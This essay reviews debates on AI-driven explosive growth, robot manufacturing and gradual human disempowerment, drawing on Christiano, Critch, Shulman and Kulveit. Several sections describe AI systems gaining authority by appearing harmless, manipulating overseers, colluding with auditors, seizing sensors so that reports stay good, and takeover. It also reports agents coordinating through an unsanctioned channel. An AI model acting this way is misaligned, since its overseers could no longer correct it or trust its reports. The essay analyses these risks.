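Economists' main objection is that production moves at the speed of its slowest essential step. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, describes a paper by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which these "weak links" restrain growth. By its estimates, output would be only 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Readers of Davidson and Hadshar made a similar point using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If 5% of a job can't be sped up, the whole job can never run more than 20 times as fast.

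Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. He expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

Twentyfold growth is just over four doublings, so at one doubling a year the respite would last just over four years. That growth would also require almost everyone to move into the remaining jobs, and a laid-off lawyer would need retraining before servicing chip-making machines. The last tasks aren't always automated quickly, either. Driverless cars completed a desert race in 2005 and still carry passengers in only some cities. Binder can answer that AI is improving much faster now, which makes it possible, but far from certain, that the last tasks will be automated within four years.

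The two sides also measure different things. Binder counts physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, because the prices of goods that machines make in huge quantities would collapse. Services such as haircuts and childcare could hold back GDP while steel production doubled every year. A slow step inside the loop, such as repairing power lines, would hold back both.

Researchers quoted in Discover's *AI Will Drive Explosive Growth in the Global Economy* reviewed the economic arguments and found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour. But they thought high confidence was unwarranted until economists understand the bottlenecks better.

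### Robots in 2026

Robot production is still small where it matters most for replacing workers. Denain and Rivière gave these estimates for Epoch AI in April 2026.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

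Extending the current trend would give about 75 million humanoids a year by 2031, but Denain and Rivière consider that projection unreliable. The starting numbers were tiny, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the machines can't yet do much useful work.

Robot prices vary widely. Four-legged robots start at around $1,600, and the Chinese firm Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Full-size humanoids cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Binder, although Tesla is aiming for $20,000. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced labour worth $30 an hour.

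Actual working hours are much lower. Figure, an American robot maker, reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had run for over 1,250 hours during 11 months at a BMW plant and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. That is about a sixth of the hours in that period. At 1,250 hours a year and half a person's speed, Binder's $30,000 robot would take 19 months to pay for itself, not counting repairs. The BMW robots loaded about 72 parts an hour, so even a 1% failure rate would mean around seven misplaced parts in a ten-hour shift, and somebody might have to fix each one. Figure said the robots' hardware failed most often at the forearm.

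Robotic arms already help make other robots, but factories still need many people. The American firm Agility currently makes 150 to 500 humanoid robots a year at its RoboFab factory, and plans to make 10,000 a year with a staff of 500. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach about 60% of that target, or 12 robots per worker per year. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take over 800,000 factory workers. They expect large plants to be far more efficient and to need between 40,000 and 120,000 workers for the same output. Neither estimate includes the people who make the parts.

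The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. If no other industry bought them, current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If robots suddenly became capable of most manual work at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. Some of their evidence comes from the Second World War, when American fighter production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year, but synthetic rubber took four years to build up from almost nothing. Their forecast assumes human managers and workers. Robots that could build robot factories would speed up production after the first few waves.

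### Why the doubling time matters for human influence

Laws, ownership and working habits usually take years to change. The EU's AI Act, for example, took 40 months to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. An industry that doubled every year would grow tenfold in that time, so legislators would be regulating something very different from what they had studied. An industry that doubled every 20 years would grow by about 12%.

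Ownership could shift just as quickly. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Somebody who lost a job and spent two years retraining and saving to buy shares would find the industry four times as large, and its early owners might already hold most of it. If industry doubled every 20 years, it would grow by only 7% in those two years. At that pace, workers could retire before their trades disappeared, and governments could try a tax, see how it worked and change it.

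Slow growth also poses a problem, because people may never see a reason to act. An industry with a 20-year doubling time grows by about 15% over a four-year term of office, much like an ordinary successful business. Voters would have plenty of time to respond, but no single year would look like an emergency.

Even a fast industrial explosion would probably start slowly enough to detect. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time because today's economy makes too few machines and too little metal. A rapid rise in machinery's share of output would be an early sign. But the most recent detailed US input-output tables cover 2017, so governments would need much faster statistics to notice this rise in time.

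## Competition or misaligned AI: what would drive the change

People would own the first robot factories and could refuse to pay for more, so anyone who predicts that infrastructure will drift away from human needs has to explain why the owners would keep building. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, thinks the main danger is AI systems that don't do what their owners want. Andrew Critch, also a researcher, puts more weight on competition, which he thinks could push people aside even if each AI system served its owner fairly well.

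Better-made AI systems would remove most of the danger if Christiano is right, but on Critch's view firms and governments would also have to agree to compete less hard.

### Targets that are easy to measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try several messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because it can't be done by trial and error. Similarly, police can count reported crimes more easily than crimes they prevented.

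Machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to score better on a target, could widen this gap. Suppose a retailer scores an AI system on how few complaints customers make. The system could cut complaints from 100 a week to 80 by improving the products, or to 20 by making the complaint form hard to find. It may never find the second option if it tries only a few ideas, but it almost certainly will if it tries millions. The number of complaints is a proxy objective, and it stops tracking customer satisfaction once the system is good enough at reducing complaints.

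Christiano also expects that companies would eventually make money mostly by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Investors would still own shares, but their advisers would manipulate them into believing that their money was changing the world as they wished.

People would notice some of this and improve the targets. The retailer could count returned goods as well as complaints. Christiano thinks such repairs would work for a while, until the economy became too complicated for people to make them unaided. People would then hand the repairs to AI systems that also worked towards measurable targets. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that these systems would be numerous and fast, and would have seen far more data about their fields than any person. Today, someone usually has to understand a field well before putting an AI system to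 work in it, but AI could take over that job too.

Companies have used poor targets for centuries, and courts, rivals and journalists have exposed many of the abuses. Christiano's argument therefore depends on AI improving manipulation faster than detection, and he estimates neither rate. He does explain why uneasy people might not respond. They would be getting richer for a time, so they could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong. Competition is also part of his explanation, because a state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

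### Systems that seek influence

The second half of *What failure looks like* concerns AI systems that try to gain influence for themselves. Suppose an electricity company trains many versions of a purchasing program and keeps those that buy most cheaply. One version buys cheaply because training gave it that goal, and another because good results will earn it a larger budget. Both get the same score, so the company can't tell them apart by their purchases.

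Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce the second version. Influence-seeking could be common, because many goals would give a system a reason to seek influence and the goal its makers intended is only one of many. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it became sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. On balance, Christiano considers it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear if nobody made a special effort to prevent them.

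AI systems that seek influence could be difficult to remove. If a company gives more authority to systems that seem harmless, these systems could gain authority by appearing harmless. Inspectors have to understand more than the systems they inspect do, so they would eventually need AI systems of their own, which might also seek influence. Christiano describes a possible collapse during a war, natural disaster or cyberattack, when many automated systems fail together and people can't recover control. People could also lose control quietly, for example if a military leader gave an order and the automated forces did not carry it out.

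A misaligned system with a proxy objective would build power plants for machines only if doing so improved its score. An influence-seeking system would have a more general reason to build them, since more electricity and chips would let it do more.

Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that failure to align AI made the future 10–20% worse in expectation. This guess averages over outcomes in which people succeed at alignment and outcomes in which they fail. If they failed as badly as possible, he would expect a loss close to 100%. In 2021, then, he took complete failure seriously but did not consider it the most likely outcome.

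### An economy judged by its results

In April 2021, Christiano published a second story, which comes closer to describing infrastructure that serves machines. AI systems begin to run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. Other AI systems invest money based on forecasts and audits that AI also produces. Huge solar farms go up, and investors rush to take part without knowing whether the boom is a bubble.

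At first, people can follow what is happening. Later, they can't tell why one robot design is better than another, so they judge by results. Shareholders receive their money, customers like the products, and cities are unharmed in simulated wars.

Some results turn out to be false. One investment adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. One factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People respond by penalising AI systems for frauds discovered months later and by adding more sensors and auditors. These measures work, and the systems learn to avoid anything that people will later discover and dislike.

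By this stage, automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. New industrial centres grow in thinly populated places, and most of their output goes into construction several steps removed from any human use. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. People are also getting beautiful new homes and excellent products. Eventually the machines take control of the sensors, so that the reports stay good whatever happens to people.

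When Critch asked about this story, Christiano confirmed that every machine in it is misaligned. Each looks for actions that people will later judge to be good, whether or not that judgement is correct. Christiano therefore rejected the reading that the machines were helpful and produced a bad result only through their interactions.

Christiano did not offer the story as a forecast. He wrote that alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse in the story than he expected. The story also depends on rapid change, with roughly three years between a somewhat strange world and a completely transformed one. He thought a slower change would be much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

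### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells several versions of a story in which nobody in particular causes the disaster. The story begins when technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry.

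The most automated firms also negotiate faster, and they start to trade mainly with one another. These firms include suppliers of materials, property, construction and utilities. New manufacturers join them with robots that can build almost anything, given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together the firms form a production web that needs nothing from companies outside it. One firm then develops software that does engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, most of the firms have replaced all their workers, who receive generous pensions.

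Each firm now roughly maximises production in its own industry. Its exact objective is a large set of numbers left over from the software's early training, which nobody can interpret. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so lawyers find it hard to show harm under the consumer welfare standard, the antitrust test based on effects on consumers. Even the firms' boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the firms' facilities, which are well defended. The firms no longer have to please anyone, and they eventually use up resources that people need to survive.

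The first three versions differ in who does what.

| Version | First jobs to go | Money | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management first | Managers, then engineers | Firms switch to digital currencies | Auditors lose the paper trail |
| Engineering first | Engineers, then managers | As above | As above |
| Banks adapt | Managers, then engineers | Some banks automate and keep the firms as customers | Regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom |

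In the version where banks adapt, some regulators respond sensibly by asking firms how their spending will benefit society. Other countries then attract the firms with lighter rules, and the stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but this would mean civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them. All three versions end with fully automated firms that people can't control.

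In a fourth, much faster version, software organisations run the economy within about a year and then build factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day. If none wore out, their number would double about every nine hours. Binder's shortest doubling time for solar-powered industry, based on energy alone, was about 16 days, so this version looks far too fast. Critch takes no position on how quickly his stories could happen, and the slower versions don't need such factories.

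### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch's post uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a social process that tends to the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the rest keep walking and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead. Persuading the whole group not to go may be easier than stopping one member from going.

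Critch thinks a control loop usually keeps such a process going. A control loop corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat does with temperature. In the production web, customers and investors make the corrections. A firm that keeps its human managers delivers later and charges more, so it loses orders until it automates or closes. If a government closed one automated firm, another would take its customers.

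The restaurant comparison is imperfect because everyone in the group presumably wants to eat there, while nobody wants the production web's final result. Critch's example of AI companies that lower their safety standards to keep up with one another is closer, since each company may dislike what they all end up doing. He also notes that some industries have had races towards higher standards, and that not all robust agent-agnostic processes are harmful.

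One way to test whether a process has this property is to ask what would happen if one participant left. A shopping street would probably survive the loss of a bakery. But no rival could soon replace ASML, so a production web that needed advanced chips would depend heavily on it. Competition could still push the other firms towards automation, but a government that controlled ASML could slow them all down.

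Critch recommends that developers give every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside, and that governments and firms reduce competition to a level people can tolerate. He considers both remedies valuable and probably necessary, but admits that nobody has worked out what that level would be in any given industry.

### Would a faithful firm harm its owners?

In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano asked why a company would maximise production if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders. He argued that such a company would also automate fully, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as possible, but would then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. If food and oxygen ran short, its AI systems would work as hard to secure them as other systems worked to secure electricity. He asked at what point a faithful AI chief executive would decide to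 do otherwise.

Critch answered that the board would gradually give up its chances to correct the AI executive. At first, the board would meet with the AI regularly to check that its decisions matched what the board wanted. The meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell the AI to act without them. The AI might warn that its decisions would get worse without the meetings, and the board would tell it to carry on anyway. Every board would wish the others would stop doing this, but they would fail to reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors.

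Suppose two companies are each worth €10 million a year to their owners, after allowing for harm from bad decisions, when both boards hold regular reviews. If only one board drops its reviews, its company is worth €12 million and the other €5 million. If both drop them, each company is worth €8 million. Each board can therefore do better for its owners by dropping reviews, whatever the other board does, but if both do so, each company's owners are €2 million a year worse off than if both had kept them.

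Christiano accepted that aligned AI systems would not automatically bargain well, but he said an AI executive that keeps its board satisfied while moving ever further from what the board wants is a central example of misalignment. A faithful executive could act quickly for a year and still hand over the company's assets when the owners asked for them.

Much of the disagreement may depend on the cost of reviews, as one reader of the exchange suggested. If a few people could correct an AI executive in a couple of days, the system would be only slightly misaligned at the start, and competition would explain most of the later harm. If the correction took nearly as much work as training the system, the original misalignment would matter much more. Suppose an unsupervised rival reinvests what it saves by skipping reviews. If reviews cost 2% of output in each period, the rival would be about 1.1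 times as large as the supervised company after five periods. If they cost 30%, it would be almost six times as large. Cheaper ways to check AI systems would therefore weaken both competition and misalignment as causes of harm.

Another reader pointed out that a higher share price doesn't always serve shareholders' interests. A company can raise its share price while poisoning the air its shareholders breathe, or by ruining a competitor in which they also own shares. An AI executive that did exactly what the company's rules required could therefore harm the company's shareholders without any fault in the AI. Companies run by people have the same problem, which governments limit with measures such as pollution laws. Critch would answer that countries compete over those laws too.

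The two researchers disagreed less at the end than at the start. Critch agreed that the AI executives in his story were imperfectly aligned and was willing to call them misaligned. He also agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run and that better alignment methods would help. Christiano agreed that competition makes firms produce and save a great deal. He warned that commercial incentives might not make AI safe enough, because boards could be satisfied with systems that only appeared to do a good job. They still disagreed about which problem most needed more researchers.

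Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would give up more and more control over their technology this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single AI-powered group at no more than about 3%. He did not derive either number from a model.

### What consumption costs a competitor

Critch's most general argument was that organisations whose only plan is to acquire more resources tend to outcompete those with other goals, such as good relationships between people and their children. The machine-and-energy example allows a rough test of this, since its output can grow 2.36-fold per period if its owners reinvest everything.

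Suppose two blocs of countries start with equal output. One gives 30% of its output to people each period and reinvests 70%, so it grows 0.70 × 2.36 = 1.65-fold. The other gives people 5% and grows 0.95 × 2.36 = 2.24-fold. After five periods, the second bloc produces about 4.6 times as much as the first.

In the table below, both blocs start at 100. The middle column adds a third bloc, which gives people a fixed 30 units per period instead of 30% of its output.

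| Period | 30% to people | 30 units to people | 5% to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 165 | 165 | 224 |
| 2 | 273 | 319 | 503 |
| 3 | 451 | 682 | 1,127 |
| 4 | 745 | 1,539 | 2,527 |
| 5 | 1,230 | 3,562 | 5,665 |

Comparing the two percentages supports Critch. The ratio between the two blocs grows by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36, each period, whether output can grow twofold or tenfold. More productive machines make both blocs richer but don't help the generous one catch up. The length of a period still matters, because five periods could take a few years or a century.

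Christiano argued that the effect would be much slower if the blocs saved similar amounts. By his estimate, someone who saved 95% while the average was 99% would lose about half their share of the world by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. In the machine-and-energy example, the loss is a little over a third. He also noted that taxes usually transfer far more than this from high savers to low savers.

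People in a bloc that falls behind can still become better off. After five periods, in the bloc that gives people 30%, output and people's consumption are both over twelve times their starting levels. Its people would suffer if the larger bloc attacked them, ignored their property rights or bought up the land and energy they needed. Christiano named war and insecure property as the most obvious dangers, and Critch agreed that harm from competition was central to his view.

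### Postponing consumption

People who care about more than growth could reinvest almost everything now and consume later. Christiano asked why such people would lose to organisations that wanted power for its own sake, since both could make the same investments. In the example, people in the low-consumption bloc are eventually better off even in total consumption, receiving 635 units in period six compared with 610 in the bloc that gives people 30%.

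Waiting works well if people want a fixed amount of goods. The bloc that gives them a fixed 30 units falls behind the rival that gives them 5% of its output, but the rival's lead peaks at 1.65 to 1 in period three. By period five, 30 units are less than 1% of the first bloc's output, and in period 15 it overtakes the rival. If people's consumption instead rose by half each period, the rival would lead by about 3 to 1 after five periods, which is still less than 4.6 to 1.

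Waiting doesn't help if people want a certain percentage. A bloc could match its rival's reinvestment for 20 periods and then start giving people 30%, but from then on it would fall behind as quickly as if it had done so from the start. The same would be true however long it waited, as long as the rival kept accumulating.

The early periods are also the hardest for people, who need food, housing and medicine immediately. Someone aged 80 can't wait for the economy to grow a hundredfold. Critch accepted that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but thought the advantage from neglecting them would matter early on, when several groups were competing to develop powerful AI. The table partly supports him, because the fixed 30 units take nearly a third of output at the start.

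An owner who postpones payouts by letting an AI-managed fund reinvest everything for decades must trust the fund to pay out when asked, so Christiano's concern about misaligned systems applies here too. Critch added that people who invest to gain influence may find it easiest to copy or buy into the organisations that only accumulate, which would strengthen the practices they had hoped to outlast.

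### Agreeing on rules

Competitors could instead agree to give people a minimum share of output. If both blocs gave people 30%, neither would fall behind. Each would be strongly tempted to cheat, since a bloc that secretly gave people only 5% would have 1.36 times the other's output after one period. Inspectors who checked every period could catch the cheating at that point. If they checked only every five periods, they might find that the cheater had 4.6 times the other bloc's output, and they would have little power to punish it.

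Carl Shulman, another participant in the exchange, thought the major powers could make such agreements work. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total of over $130 trillion. A handful of governments could therefore force others to slow down, and could accept large losses themselves and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Governments already regulate companies for far less serious reasons than human extinction, and they have so far avoided nuclear war. Honest AI advisers would also warn them about the danger. Shulman concluded that competition between company boards could hardly destroy humanity unless AI systems also badly failed to serve their owners.

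Critch replied with a story about two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares mainly about efficient business emerges in one culture and makes it more productive. The change is too gradual to prompt leaders to hold talks. The other culture starts to fall behind, so it lets a similar group grow. Each step looks like a sensible response to a rival, but eventually the people who wanted to protect human values lose control in both cultures.

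Other readers asked why the AI systems wouldn't negotiate a better deal themselves. An AI executive that foresaw the danger could suggest a pact to its board and approach other companies, whose systems might have reached the same conclusion. Critch thought the systems would agree more easily on simple goals, such as higher production, than on complicated ones, such as protecting what people value. The parts of each company that handled production could then cooperate so well with one another that they overwhelmed the people they worked for.

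Christiano asked for a concrete example. An American widget maker that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose money, so competition should eliminate such sharing. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained, but ordinary profit-seeking firms would do that too. He never showed why production departments in rival countries would cooperate better than their governments, and this is probably the weakest step in his argument.

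According to METR, agents that an AI developer was testing in 2026 set up an unsanctioned channel and used it to coordinate. The incident shows that AI agents can organise without permission, which makes it harder to rely on separate systems to check one another. But these agents worked for a single developer and were not competing for customers, so the incident is poor evidence that rival firms' systems would cooperate against their owners. It is closer to Christiano's concern about systems that don't do what their operators want than to Critch's concern about markets.

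Shulman was optimistic but thought it possible, though unlikely, that the United States and China would wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks. His argument assumes that a few governments remain far stronger than everyone else. If AI let small companies or countries match the major powers before those powers could stop them, an agreement among a handful of governments would no longer be enough.

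## The gradual disempowerment argument, premise by premise

Carl Shulman's hope that a few powerful governments could restrain competition assumes that those governments would still work for their people. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour or taxes has less reason to look after them. They apply the same reasoning to the economy and to culture. Their argument has six premises:

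1. The economy, states and culture serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on course in two ways: through deliberate acts such as voting, and because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
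4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues conclude that gradual progress in AI could permanently disempower humanity without a sudden takeover. They would call this an existential catastrophe even if people survived, because humanity could never recover its potential. The conference version of their paper, *Position* (2025), is a position paper, which argues a case rather than reporting an experiment.

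| Premise | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empirical, with a judgement about "fairly well" | Institutions that already ignore most people |
| 2 | A conceptual distinction and a claim about history | States that mistreat people they need, or serve people they don't |
| 3 | A prediction | An automated economy that voters and owners still control |
| 4 | Empirical | AI that weakens bad incentives more than it strengthens them |
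| 5 | Empirical | Systems that reliably correct one another |
| 6 | Partly a definition, partly a prediction | A group of people that keeps real control |

Kulveit and colleagues argue separately that AI will replace people, a claim that is not among the six premises. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi adds a seventh premise, that people will increasingly let AI systems act without supervision because supervised systems lose to unsupervised ones. On this account, disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to disobey anyone or work together against people.

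### Deliberate influence and being needed

People exert explicit influence when they try to steer a system, such as by voting, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes or cooperation. A mining company in a remote town might pay for a clinic because sick miners can't work. If driverless trucks replaced the miners, the company would lose its commercial reason to fund the clinic, and residents would have to vote for a clinic or pay for one themselves.

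The two kinds of influence overlap. A strike is deliberate, but it works only because the employer needs the strikers. An employer that has already replaced them loses nothing when they strike. Officials, however, count a vote the same way whether or not the voter has a job. The third premise is therefore easy to accept for strikes but much harder to establish for votes.

### Whether institutions serve people now

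Kulveit and colleagues' first premise is only that these systems broadly give people what they want. Global life expectancy has risen from about 32 years in 1900 to over 70 now, so economies and states have at least helped people stay alive. thezvi thinks the systems often do a terrible job, but that modern societies have so much to spare that a terrible job is good enough.

Some critics reply that institutions had become less responsive to most people before AI agents existed. If so, people could lose their remaining influence more easily than an argument that starts from healthy institutions implies. Political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with government decisions on 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002. They found that average citizens' views had almost no effect after accounting for the views of richer people and organised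 interest groups. But other political scientists later found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of these questions, and that policy matched middle-income preferences on nearly half of the rest.

Critics also point to declining literacy. The share of American adults in the lowest literacy band rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, and people who struggle with complicated texts may be slower to notice that an institution has stopped serving them. Literacy is only an indirect measure of people's ability to notice this, though, and many judge institutions by their own bills and hospital visits.

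The objection also weakens the second premise. American institutions needed workers and taxpayers throughout this period. If they neglected most people anyway, being needed gave people less protection than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, and losing that protection would matter less. The objection and the premise can both be true if being needed protects people from the worst treatment but doesn't ensure that they are treated well.

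### The economy without wages

Most people influence the economy by earning money and spending it. To support this, Kulveit and colleagues cite US figures that put consumer spending at about 70% of GDP and labour's share at about 60%. Consumer spending was about 68% of GDP in 2025, but labour's share has been less steady than they suggest. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' series for businesses outside farming, it fell from about 63% of output in 2000 to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of that fall came before AI could do much office work.

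Consumer spending rose from about 66% of GDP in 2000 even as labour's share fell, because people also live on pensions, benefits and income from property. The two series cover different parts of the economy, but they show that spending can hold up for decades while labour's share declines. Neither figure would therefore give much early warning that people were losing influence.

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to replace people for several reasons besides competition. An accountant takes years to train, while a firm can copy an AI system as soon as it has the computing power. Taxes and regulations also give firms a reason to choose machines. An American employer who pays a worker $60,000 owes another $4,590 in payroll tax and must follow safety and minimum-wage laws that don't apply to software.

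People might also stop preparing for jobs before AI can do them. If students expect AI to read X-rays, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals that can't find radiologists will buy the AI sooner. So far the evidence from radiology is against this. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but American hospitals still offered record numbers of training places in 2025.

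In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe how AI could gradually replace the staff of a large office. They imagine an AI system that works 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee and costs $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than a person. In their scenario, most firms dismiss no one at first but hire fewer graduates. Later they stop hiring juniors, and a recession or a bad quarter gives them a reason to lay off the ones they still have. Better systems then replace managers until only the top executives remain, and a few boards eventually replace those too. Drago and Laine call the last step their most speculative, and accept that regulation, unions and clients who value personal contact could slow the process.

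Wages might rise during much of this. In a simulation that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow while people still do some essential tasks, then collapse shortly before full automation. In another version, where automation never reaches the last tasks, wages fall sharply and later recover. Rising pay is therefore weak evidence that workers are safe, and a fall in pay may not be permanent.

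Economists often answer that people will always have some work because of comparative advantage, though this doesn't guarantee them a living wage. Machine time is limited, so it makes sense to give people some of the work even if machines are better at every job. But if a machine can do an hour of somebody's work for 50 cents, no employer will pay that person more than 50 cents for it. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in a podcast interview posted by Wilbin that even this work might disappear, because involving slow and unreliable people in fast automated production is itself costly. A firm loses money on a worker who saves it $2 an hour but takes $3 an hour to check.

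The more serious objection is that people don't need wages if they own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that all income would then come from capital, which people own. If AI systems did earn wages, their owners could make so many copies that competition would push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and pay the proceeds to people. The essay finds no reason why competition would lead AI systems to own property, since a person can compete just as well by letting an AI invest on their behalf without supervision.

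A calculation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose everybody earns the same wage, the richest tenth of people own 80% of the capital, and wages fall from 60% of national income to 5%.

| Share of national income | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60% | 5% |
| Income from capital | 40% | 95% |
| Received by the richest tenth | 38% | 76.5% |
| Received by everyone else | 62% | 23.5% |

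People receive all the income in both cases, but nine in ten of them have lost more than half of their share. The government could restore it by taxing about half of the richest tenth's capital income and giving the money to everyone else. Because of ownership, not all humans would lose their economic influence, but most people would be safe only if the state kept taxing on their behalf.

Duvenaud doubts that ownership is secure even for the rich. He notes that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because landowners remained among the richest people in Britain for most of the nineteenth century, and they lost ground to other people, who had their own votes and businesses. Duvenaud describes property rights as one of the vaguer parts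 of his argument, and says he has no decisive story in which people fail to keep even a small income from the machine economy.

### Why states look after citizens

If most people came to live on taxes paid by a few owners, the argument would depend on whether the state had a reason to keep collecting that money for them. Duvenaud says in the interview, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," and states have historically needed citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. They also rely on most people to obey the law without being forced, because no government can police every household.

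Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Autonomous weapons might carry out such an order. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could stop protests before they grew large enough to matter, and that AI-written laws could become too complicated for people to challenge without AI help.

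thezvi thinks taxes matter less than this. Millions of Americans pay no federal income tax and still vote, and he gives more weight to people's ability to rebel or refuse to work. If he is right, automated police would threaten people's influence more than the loss of their tax payments would.

### Schooling and the vote

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states provided public schooling and the vote because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later.

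The history of schooling supports part of this. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan studied 109 countries over 200 years in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021). State-run primary schools appeared almost a century before democracy on average, so governments had reasons of their own to build them. But Paglayan's later work, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, suggests that one reason was obedience. After a civil war in 1859, for example, Chile's government expanded schooling in the rebel provinces to teach respect for authority. Rulers needed something from the population, but they weren't necessarily trying to give people what they wanted.

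The vote fits the claim less well. Britain tripled its electorate in 1918, after a war that had required millions of soldiers and munitions workers. But the same law excluded women under 30, including many who had made the munitions, so being needed doesn't fully explain who got the vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a war. Switzerland relied on women's work for just as long but kept them out of federal elections until 1971.

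The American South is a harder case. Its cotton farms depended heavily on Black workers, first as slaves and later as poorly paid tenants. From the 1890s, Southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to stop most Black citizens from voting, and many could not vote until 1965. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that Western elites extended the vote mainly to prevent revolution. Being needed seems to give people power only when they can refuse to cooperate, and a state or employer that can force them to work may treat them worse because it needs them.

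So history is good evidence for a narrow version of the second premise. States that need people have a reason to keep them alive, teach them useful skills and avoid provoking revolt. Whether those people also gain a say in government depends on how well they can organise and how hard it would be to repress them.

### States that live on oil and diamonds

Resource-rich states are the opposite test case, because their governments can raise money without much help from citizens. Drago and Laine name the "intelligence curse" after the resource curse, the idea that oil or mineral wealth can leave a country worse governed. In their version, AI would become the source of income, and powerful people would lose their reason to invest in everyone else. They add that if AI outperformed even the most talented people, nobody could rise through ability, and today's distribution of power could become permanent.

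The resource curse is disputed. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on resources did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) answered that the effect appeared only after about 1980, once governments had taken control of oil income from foreign companies. That would fit the argument about AI, since the money has to reach rulers before it can make them less dependent on voters. It also suggests that the harm depends on who controls the income, and governments can change who does.

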